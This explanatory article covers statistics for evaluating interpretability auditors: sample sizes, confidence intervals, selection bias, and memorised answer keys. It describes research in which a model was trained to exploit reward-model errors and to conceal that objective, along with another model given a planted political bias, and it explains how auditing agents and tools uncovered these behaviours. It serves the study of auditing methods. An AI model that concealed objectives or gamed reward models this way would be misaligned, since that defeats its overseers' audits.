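# Statistical evaluation of interpretability auditing methods: sample sizes, variance and metrics

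## What is an interpretability auditor, and how is one tested?

Large language models learn their behaviour from training data instead of having it programmed line by line, so developers find out what a model does mostly by trying it. Testers can miss bad behaviour that appears only in conversations they didn't think to try, and training can also teach a model to deny a behaviour when asked about it. Alignment auditing is the search for such hidden behaviour. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. An interpretability auditor is a method, tool or agent that uses those internals, usually alongside ordinary conversation, to work out what the model under examination (the target model) does or hides.

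Auditors are hard to test on ordinary models because nobody knows for certain what an auditor should find. If it reports nothing, it may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular behaviour and check whether the auditor can find it. Such a model is called a "model organism", a term from biology for a species that laboratories study as a stand-in for others. Each model organism takes work to build, so there are never many of them. Most of the statistical problems with these tests come from this small number and from variation between attempts, since the same auditor can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

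### What goes in and what comes out

Most of the auditors in recent tests are investigator agents, which are language models that use auditing tools over several steps and then state their findings. The agent in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It is told to identify the target model's planted behaviour. It can set the target's standing instructions, send it messages and continue a conversation, and in most configurations it also has one extra tool. The agent repeatedly sends a prompt or calls the tool, reads the result, forms a guess and sends another prompt to check it. For example, one target model had a planted scepticism towards AI regulation. The tool found internal signals related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed.

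After the agent has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), the software prompts it to summarise its findings as ten predictions. Another language model, the judge, compares these with the true behaviour and marks the run a success if any of them matches. Ten guesses make success easier, so success rates under this rule can't be compared directly with those from tests that allow only one answer.

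### The tools

As a model processes text, each layer in turn computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. Interpretability tools read or change these numbers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation down into a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. A person or another language model then works out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the passages where it is most active. The logit lens takes an activation from partway through the model and converts it into words using the step the model normally applies only at the end. This gives a rough list of what the model was about to write at that point. To make a steering vector, researchers run contrasting prompts through the model, such as honest and dishonest answers, and take the difference between the resulting activations. They then add that difference to the model's activations while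 it writes, to push its output in one direction.

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders give their results in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Anthropic describes three kinds of training material: questions about a target model's instructions, simple yes/no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The last task hints at a problem with scoring oracles, because an oracle may succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that without reading anything further from the activations. Anthropic's researchers also raise the broader worry that an oracle's explanation may reflect the oracle's understanding more than the target model's.

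A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations without being asked a question. One copy of the target model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. They also found that the descriptions contain invented details. For example, when the model reads a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who appears nowhere in the text. The theme tends to be right even when the details are wrong, so a judge who accepts a correct theme will rate an NLA higher than a judge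 who requires correct details.

### The auditing game of 2025

In an auditing game, auditors who do not know the planted behaviour try to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known one.

The planted behaviour concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human raters. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, even for omelettes. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that described these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which the researchers had held out as a check. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly rated them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a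 general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. At that stage the model readily disclosed this objective, which would have made the audit too easy, so they also trained it never to reveal it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that define it) and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause.

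Three teams succeeded, while the team that could only send messages to the model failed. Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the small part of the training data that discussed reward-model errors, after which the full list of errors was easy to get. On the fastest team, one researcher found this data in 90 minutes by prompting the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searching through the SAE features that became active.

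An ordinary search of the training documents by similarity of meaning, using the same sentence as the query, found the incriminating documents just as well. The researchers had at first taken the result as a success for interpretability. SAEs did add something in a harder case. Searching the data with a chocolate-laden recipe returns only more recipes, but the features active while the model writes such a recipe include some about reward-model errors, and switching those features on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared.

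Anthropic attributes the one failure among the four teams to the missing training data, which is plausible given how the others won. But the losing team also lacked the weights and had different members, so the game alone can't separate these explanations. The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The model itself may also have been easier to audit because of the synthetic documents, as one of the paper's authors agreed in a discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* on the web forum LessWrong. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about reward-model errors in 2.4 per cent of samples, which the author called purely an artefact of the training.

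Outsiders could not check any of this on the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, December 2025). They used the same documents but replaced the later training stages with a simpler method that shows the model pairs of better and worse answers. Like the original, the replica exploited errors that its training had not covered, but its secret was harder to draw out. Having the original model write the user's side of the conversation had revealed something in 1.2 per cent of samples, and having it narrate about "the assistant" in the third person had done so in 11.4 per cent. On the replica, both rates fell to nearly zero in 100 samples each.

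That difference is real for the narration trick, but it may be due to chance for the user trick. If the true rate were still 1.2 per cent, 100 independent samples would contain no success about 30 per cent of the time (0.988^100 ≈ 0.30). In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues also found one SAE feature that fires where the model exploits an error, but they ran no auditing game and say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team win.

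### Why agents replaced human teams

A human team can play a given auditing game only once, because afterward its members know the answer. People also differ in skill, and Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. Software agents avoid these problems because researchers can start any number of identical copies from the same point. To test a tool, researchers can give it to half of the copies and compare the two groups' averages.

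The post introduces three agents, each with its own test:

- The investigator agent played the 2025 auditing game with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools. It won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. Single agents tended to fix on an early guess, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the figure to 42 per cent.
- The evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88 per cent of runs its test could tell a model with the planted behaviour from a model without it.
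- The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It brought up seven of ten planted behaviours, in the form of a large pile of transcripts that a person still had to read.

The figures of 13, 42, 88 and 70 per cent cannot be used to rank the auditors. The evaluation agent has the highest figure, but it was told what to look for. Even the investigator's two figures are not directly comparable, since each attempt counted in the 42 per cent figure contains many attempts of the kind counted in the 13 per cent figure.

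Anthropic lists other reasons for caution. The researchers developed the investigator on the same auditing game, so its score there may overstate its ability, despite their precautions. Planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident. Agents also sometimes fail where people would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent will not necessarily help a human auditor.

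### Findings and scores

Some auditors return an open-ended finding, such as "this model puts chocolate in recipes because it expects reward models to like it". A judge decides whether the finding matches the truth, and the usual summary is the share of runs that the judge passes. A lucky guess is unlikely because the range of possible behaviours is so wide. Partly correct findings are a harder problem. If an auditor reports the chocolate but misses the motive, whether it passes depends entirely on how the researchers wrote the marking rule.

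Other auditors answer a yes/no question with a number, such as the probability that a model has a given behaviour. Scoring these answers requires no interpretation, but the test set must include cases where the correct answer is no, because otherwise an auditor that always answers yes would get a perfect score. Researchers must also either choose a cut-off between yes and no or use a metric that doesn't need one, such as AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The same tool can produce both kinds of output. For example, an activation oracle can answer both "What is the secret word?" and "Does this text express a positive sentiment?", but doing well on one of these questions is weak evidence that it will do well on the other.

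### Uplift and its uncertainty

Uplift is how much better an auditor does with a tool than without it. Investigator agents find many planted behaviours through conversation alone, so a success rate measured only with the tool includes successes that didn't need it. Such a rate can also make a useful tool look poor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with NLAs won the 2025 auditing game only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, but agents without them won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. These results aren't comparable with the 13 per cent from July 2025, because that agent could search the training data and these could not.

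Any such figure is an estimate from a limited number of runs. For example, Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent with SAEs 16 times on the model with the planted scepticism about AI regulation, and the agent found the behaviour 8 times. Those 16 runs are a sample from the unlimited number of runs they could have made. The share of successes in the sample, 0.5, is an estimate of the success rate across all those possible runs.

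Variance measures how widely single results scatter: it is the average squared distance from the mean. When each result is 1 or 0 and a share p of them are 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which here is 0.25. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited sample would give. For n independent runs it is the square root of the variance divided by n:

√(0.25 / 16) = 0.125

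A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which here is 26% to 74%. The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate.

Without SAEs the agent found the behaviour in 1 run of 16, so the estimated uplift is 44 percentage points. For separate samples, the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which here is 14 points. The interval for the uplift therefore runs from roughly 17 to 71 points, though the formula is poor for rates as close to zero as 1 in 16. SAEs very probably helped on this model, but the size of the benefit is unclear. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose this model to illustrate a tool making a difference, and SAEs gave little benefit across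 their whole benchmark. Another thousand runs on the same model would make the interval very narrow but wouldn't show how much SAEs help on other models.

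## How far off can a score from a few examples be?

If an auditor's true success rate is 50 per cent and researchers run it ten times, its score will be off by 20 percentage points or more about a third of the time, even if the experiment has no flaws. The typical size of the error depends only on the true rate and the number of runs.

### The standard error of a success rate

Suppose that an auditor succeeds with probability p on each run, that the runs are independent, and that a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is then p. A success lies 1 − p above this average and a failure lies p below it, so the variance of a single result is:

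p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of successes in n runs has variance np(1 − p). The success rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In percentage points, this gives:

| Runs | True rate 50% | True rate 80% or 20% | True rate 95% or 5% |
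|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For an auditor that succeeds half the time, a 95% interval extends roughly 31 percentage points each way with 10 runs and roughly 10 with 100.

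### Why "plus or minus two standard errors" fails

Statisticians call the usual interval, with its 1.96 standard errors on each side, the normal or Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. This approximation can be poor with ten runs, which can produce only eleven different scores. When the true rate is near 0 or 1, those scores pile up at one end instead of forming a bell.

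A second problem is that the formula needs the true rate p, which nobody knows, so researchers use the observed rate instead. If an auditor wins every run, the observed rate is 1, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/n) = 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, however many runs there are. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model-written text, gives the example of 180 successes in 180 attempts, for which the normal interval is 100% to 100%.

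An auditor with a true success rate of 90% will score 10 out of 10 in 35% of ten-run tests. Each time, the interval shrinks to the single value 100% and excludes the true rate. Across all possible scores, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only 65% of the time. Statisticians call this percentage the interval's coverage.

The normal interval can also include impossible values. In the AuditBench example, the agent without sparse autoencoders found the planted behaviour in 1 run of 16, which gives an interval from −6% to 18%.

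### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids putting the observed rate into the standard error. It takes each possible true rate p in turn and checks whether the observed rate, written p̂, lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from p. The interval consists of every p that passes:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n, where z = 1.96

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and solving it gives the two ends of the interval:

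[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For k successes in n runs, the middle of the interval is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84). This is nearly the success rate the auditor would have with two more successes and two more failures, which shifts the middle towards 50%. The shift shrinks as n grows. For 3 successes in 4 runs, the middle is 4.92/7.84 = 0.63 and the half-width is 0.33, so the interval runs from 30% to 95%.

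The Clopper–Pearson interval is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution, which is the true distribution of the number of successes, instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which a score at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and its upper end is the true rate at which a score at least as low would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. Its coverage is at least 95 per cent whatever the true rate, but it is usually higher, and the interval is wider than necessary. For the auditor with a true rate of 90 per cent and ten runs, coverage is 99 per cent with Clopper–Pearson and 93 per cent with Wilson.

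A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate was before the test. The common uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After k successes in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the middle 95 per cent of it is the "credible interval". Given the prior, the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of lying inside this interval. People often misread ordinary confidence intervals as saying the same thing. The credible interval depends on the prior, and with five runs that dependence can be considerable.

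| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | 33% to 117% | 30% to 95% | 19% to 99% | 28% to 95% |
| 8 in 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% | 48% to 94% |
| 5 in 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 48% to 100% | 54% to 100% |
| 0 in 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11% | 0% to 12% | 0% to 11% |

The three better methods differ far less from one another than from the normal interval, but none of them gives a precise estimate from a small sample. An auditor that scores 8 out of 10 could have a true success rate as low as 50% or as high as 94%. An auditor that fails 40% of the time would still score 5 out of 5 about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Three of the four teams won the 2025 auditing game. Even if those had been four runs of one auditor under identical conditions, its true success rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 95%.

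### When nothing happens in n attempts

Auditors often produce a count of zero, for instance no false alarms on a set of harmless models. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a zero is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

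Under the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on a rate is about 3/n after zero cases in n attempts. With 30 attempts, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The approximation is less accurate with 10 attempts, where the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. By symmetry, the 95% lower bound after n successes in n attempts is about 1 − 3/n.

The upper limit of the Wilson interval for 0 in 30 is 11.4 per cent, slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because the Wilson interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end while the rule of three puts the whole 5 per cent at one end. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which tested Claude, Gemini and GPT models 30 times in each condition, reports this interval for many of its cells.

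All of these intervals describe what would happen if researchers repeated the same test. *Not the Same Protector* used a single scenario, so its intervals can't support conclusions about how the models behave in other scenarios, a limit stated in its appendix. The formulas also assume that attempts are independent. When results share a source, the correct interval can be several times wider. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), intervals that allowed for shared prompts and games were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson's.

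### Is 8 out of 10 better than 5 out of 10?

Suppose one auditor succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and another in 5 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two auditors were equally good, given that 13 of the 20 runs succeeded. In that case, each of the 77,520 ways to choose the 13 successful runs would be equally likely. The first auditor gets exactly 8 successes in 11,340 of these ways, 9 in 2,100 and 10 in 120, which makes 13,560 ways, or 17.5 per cent. A gap at least this large in the second auditor's favour is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.35.

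Two equally good auditors would therefore differ this much about one time in three. If one auditor scores 5 out of 10, a score of 9 for the other gives p = 0.14, and only a score of 10 brings p below the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.03).

A high p-value isn't evidence that the auditors are equal. Combining the two Wilson intervals gives an interval for the difference that runs from 11 points in favour of the second auditor to 60 points in favour of the first. A Bayesian calculation with separate uniform priors gives a 91 per cent probability that the first auditor is better. This is weaker evidence than it seems beside p = 0.35, because the priors rule out an exact tie and treat very large gaps as quite plausible. Someone who expected most auditing tools to make little difference would get a probability closer to 50 per cent.

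The evidence for the larger AuditBench contrast is stronger. Runs with sparse autoencoders succeeded 8 times in 16, compared with 1 in 16 without them, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.015. The combined Wilson method puts the uplift between 13 and 66 percentage points, slightly lower than the 17 to 71 from the normal formula.

### Why significant results from small tests are too large

Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05. In a small test, only a large observed difference can pass this threshold, so the differences that pass tend to be larger than the true differences.

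Suppose that a tool raises an agent's success rate from 50 to 70 per cent, and that researchers run the agent ten times with the tool and ten times without. Fisher's test can't give a significant result unless the observed rates differ by at least 50 points, so any significant uplift will be at least two and a half times the true uplift of 20 points. A calculation over all possible pairs of scores shows that about 95 per cent of such experiments would find no significant effect, and that the average uplift in the other 5 per cent would be 62 points.

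The exaggeration shrinks as a test's power (its probability of detecting a real effect) increases. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* simulated 100,000 experiments at each sample size and found that significant results averaged 1.8 times the true effect when power was 22 per cent and 1.4 times when it was 46 per cent. Very small effects are exaggerated most. In simulations for *Big data approaches to decomposing heterogeneity across the autism spectrum*, significant results overestimated a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations by more than 300 per cent in a sample of 50 and by more than 350 per cent in a sample of 20.

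Some published "exaggeration ratios" overstate how much the significance threshold inflates estimates. They use the average size of the estimates, ignoring direction, and that average is above the true effect even when no result has been discarded. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives a case with 10 per cent power in which the ratio is about 3.5 among significant results and 1.4 among all results. The 62-point figure above doesn't have this problem because it takes direction into account, so the average over all experiments would be exactly the true effect of 20 points.

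When a small study finds a significant effect, noise has often pushed the result over the threshold. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a known fallacy to think that an effect must be strong because it was significant even in a tiny sample. Noise also often inflates the top score when researchers try several tools and report the one that scored highest, even if they never compute a p-value. A fresh set of runs on the chosen tool corrects for this, as long as the researchers report the new result whatever it is.

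### The dispute over central-limit intervals

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged language-model researchers to report how precise their scores are and recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that scores need error bars but argue that CLT-based ones fail for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Such tests are becoming more common because expert-made items are expensive. Bowyer et al. mention a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million.

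For their main simulation, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The 95% central-limit interval contained it 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results to see how much the average moves, also contained the true rate less often than they should. Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

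Bowyer and colleagues call the central-limit result "a fairly catastrophic failure". That description is fair for the smallest sets but too strong for coverage of 92.5 per cent. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every possible number of successes in a set of n items is equally likely, so a fraction 2/(n + 1) of sets are all successes or all failures. For these sets, the central-limit interval shrinks to a point and misses the true rate. They make up half of all sets with 3 items and 18 per cent of sets with 10, but only 2 per cent of sets with 100. With 100 items and a true rate of 50 per cent, coverage is about 94 per cent and the choice of interval hardly matters, but it matters a good deal for auditors because many of their success rates are close to 0 or 1.

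The simulation also favours the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that those intervals use as their prior. Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of this by repeating the simulation with true rates drawn from other distributions and with rates fixed at 50, 80 and 95 per cent. The mismatch made some Bayesian intervals too wide for small sets, but in general they had coverage no worse than the central-limit intervals.

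Bowyer and colleagues accept that central-limit methods work well enough when their assumptions hold. They still favor the alternatives, arguing that it is hard to say in advance how many items are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse for large samples. This argument is convincing for a single success rate, because a standard Python library computes the Wilson interval in one line.

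Two studies from 2026 agree that the normal interval should be replaced but disagree on the replacement. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the normal interval's coverage was erratic and consistently below 95 per cent. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the target, though it dropped to 89 per cent at a sample size of 11 and a true rate of 95 per cent. The paper favours the Agresti–Coull interval, which is similar to Wilson's but slightly wider.

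Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests with 15 to 100 items and chose Wilson intervals for single success rates. He disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two models on the same items. In his simulations, an older non-Bayesian interval had better worst-case coverage than their Bayesian method and ran much faster. His software reports no statistics below 15 items, but that limit is a practical choice only loosely based on his simulations, and Clopper–Pearson intervals remain valid for any number of runs. The disagreement over methods doesn't yet affect most researchers, since only 16 per cent of more than 400 benchmark papers in a survey Arawjo cites reported any statistics.

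### What a small test can still do

One success proves that something is possible if luck and leaked information can't explain it. The auditing game showed that a team with access to a model's training data can uncover a hidden objective, and one winning team would have been enough to show this. A success proves less when the answer is easier to guess. An auditor is very unlikely to describe an unusual planted behaviour correctly by luck, but one that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin will get five in a row right about 3 per cent of the time.

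A small test can also refute a bold claim. If an auditor really succeeded 90 per cent of the time, it would score 1 in 5 or worse in only about one of every 2,200 five-run tests, so a score that low is enough to reject the claim. A small test can also detect a very large difference. If an agent wins 5 runs of 5 with a tool and 0 of 5 without it, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.008, which is evidence that the tool helps, at least on the model tested.

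Frequent faults are easy to find too. If an auditor invents findings in 20 per cent of its runs, there is an 89 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once in ten runs. For a fault that affects 1 per cent of runs, the chance is only about 10 per cent. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without the fault to show that it is rarer than 1 per cent.

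## What goes wrong when the test cases are chosen by hand?

More test cases reduce random error, but they don't correct a bias in how researchers chose the cases. Suppose an auditor would find 40 per cent of the hidden behaviours that occur in real models, but the researchers happen to test it on a kind of behaviour that it finds 70 per cent of the time. As they add cases, its score settles at 70 per cent. If b is the bias (here 0.3) and p is the success rate on the kind of case chosen, the average squared error of the score is:

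b² + p(1 − p)/n

The square root of this is the typical error, which is 33 percentage points with 10 cases and still 30 with 1,000. With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval narrows to between 67% and 73%, so the larger test makes the wrong estimate look more reliable.

Nobody can calculate b for a real auditor, because nobody has a full list of real hidden behaviours to sample from. Researchers can only look for specific ways their cases might favour the auditor.

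### Cases chosen because the method worked

Researchers who build an auditor usually try it on several examples and turn the promising ones into a test. Suppose they start with 100 planted behaviours. The auditor finds each of the 50 easy ones 90 per cent of the time and each of the 50 hard ones 10 per cent of the time, so its true success rate is 50 per cent. The researchers run it once on each behaviour and keep the 50 or so that it finds.

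On those first runs the score is 100 per cent by construction. Fresh runs on the same behaviours lower it to 82 per cent, because nine in ten of the behaviours kept are easy ones (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). This removes the part of the exaggeration that came from luck. The other 32 points come from having discarded most of the hard behaviours, and more runs will not remove them. Researchers can avoid the problem by finalising the list of behaviours before they try the auditor on any of them.

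Neuroscientists have made a similar mistake by using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability, reports that these "non-independent" analyses of brain scans produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

### Tools tuned on the cases that score them

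A score also rises when researchers tune the tool on the same cases they use to score it. When they adjust a prompt or a setting and keep the version that scores higher, they keep some changes that help only on those cases. Anthropic gave this warning about its investigator agent, which it developed and later evaluated on the same auditing game.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) compared training data, layers and other settings using AObench, their own set of eleven tests for activation oracles. Their final recipe raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where chance is 0. Since they used the same tests to choose the settings and to measure the result, some of that gain may not carry over to new tasks. The effect is probably small here, because they compared only a few settings and the largest single step, to 0.310, came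 from replacing a training dataset that they had independent reasons to think was poor.

The most extreme version of this bias is to score a tool on its own training examples. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations directly, to detect when a model had changed its answer to suit the user. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.77 on its training examples, and they warn that this is probably an overestimate. An activation consists of thousands of numbers, and there were only 20 prompts. A classifier with that many inputs can often separate 20 examples even if the labels are random. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the activations contained the information at all, which makes it hard to count the activation oracle's failure to find it as a fault of the oracle.

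### Answers the agent already knows

Published discoveries are convenient test cases because the answers already exist, but a language model may have read those answers during training. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* using circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one task inside a model. Most of the components in these circuits are attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. The rest are MLPs, which process the information at a single position.

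Haklay and colleagues took six circuits that human researchers had already explained:

| Task for the model | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to…") | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| The same task | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
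| Supply the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Recall which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 tried to work out what each component did, one component at a time. It could see which words a head attended to, apply the logit lens, or replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt to see whether the model's prediction changed. After each round of results, the agent proposed several explanations and designed experiments to decide between them. Claude then grouped the components by function. For comparison, a "one-shot" system explained each component in a single pass, using a fixed set of results from the same tools. GPT-5, as the judge, matched every explanation to one of the published ones.

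The researchers ran the component analysis three times per task and the grouping five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations but did not consistently match them, and the agent did about as well as the one-shot system.

This result is weak evidence that letting an agent design its own experiments adds little, because the score covers only the final answer. The agent got no credit for checking its ideas on new prompts, which the one-shot system couldn't do. The comparison is also a poor test of the value of experiments if both systems could have reached the answers without running any.

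Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the GPT-2 Small circuit for the recipient task, without giving it any results or web access. The answer they print assigns 16 of the 18 heads to their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. This was not obvious from the main experiment, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and it reproduced the findings imperfectly.

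An agent can also guess the answer. When asked about the circuit for tracking objects in boxes, Claude said each time that it didn't recognise the circuit, yet it often described an algorithm much like the published one. Some answer keys make guessing very easy. In the task about years, one published group consists of all the MLPs and the other of all the heads, so an agent can sort the components correctly by type alone.

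To find out whether the systems used the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

They ran both systems on the GPT-2 recipient task at seven noise levels α, three times each. Accuracy hardly changed at the lower levels but fell substantially once α passed 0.7. A system working from memory alone would have scored the same at every level, so the evidence affected the systems' answers.

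How much memory contributed is still unclear. At moderate noise levels, the systems may have relied on memory, or they may have found the real pattern despite the noise. The second is plausible because at α = 0.5 the word that a head really attends to keeps half its weight in every prompt, while the shuffled half falls on different words. The drop at high noise is also ambiguous, because shuffled results are false evidence and could lead a system to abandon a correct memory. A cleaner test would use circuits that researchers explained only after the agent's training data ended.

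### Errors in the answer key

Some of the disagreements between the agent and the published explanations probably came from errors in the explanations. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of them.

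The Wilson interval for the 42% figure runs from 34% to 50%, so even allowing for sampling error, the label doesn't describe what the head usually does on ordinary text. But 42% is far more than chance when there are many earlier words to attend to, and the original label came from a narrower set of prompts. "Sometimes a previous-token head" may be the fairest description, but an answer key with one label per head can't include that qualification.

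The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. According to its published explanation, a group of 40 heads fetches the correct object. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 heads gave the correct object the most attention in more than half of the examples, and individual heads ranged from 2 to 90 per cent. For one head, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt highest in 66 per cent of examples.

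An auditor loses marks for describing a head accurately when the head's published label is wrong. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, an auditor that describes every head accurately scores about 80 per cent, while one that has memorised the labels scores 100 per cent.

Correcting the labels isn't always possible, because a circuit may have several equally good explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test, so an auditor who answers B would be wrong according to an answer key that lists A. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations with more data of the same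 kind. They would have to force A to 1 while the input is 0, which changes the output and so rules out the explanation that only B matters.

### Scoring without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, then exchanging their weights should barely change what the model predicts. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers exchange each set separately and measure how far the model's predicted probabilities for the next token move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions. The distance between two heads is the average of the two effects:

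distance = ½(√JSD from exchanging KQ + √JSD from exchanging OV)

They measure this for every pair of heads on 40 examples, then calculate how well a proposed grouping fits the distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), which approaches 1 when the head is much closer to its own group than to any other and is negative when it is closer to another group.

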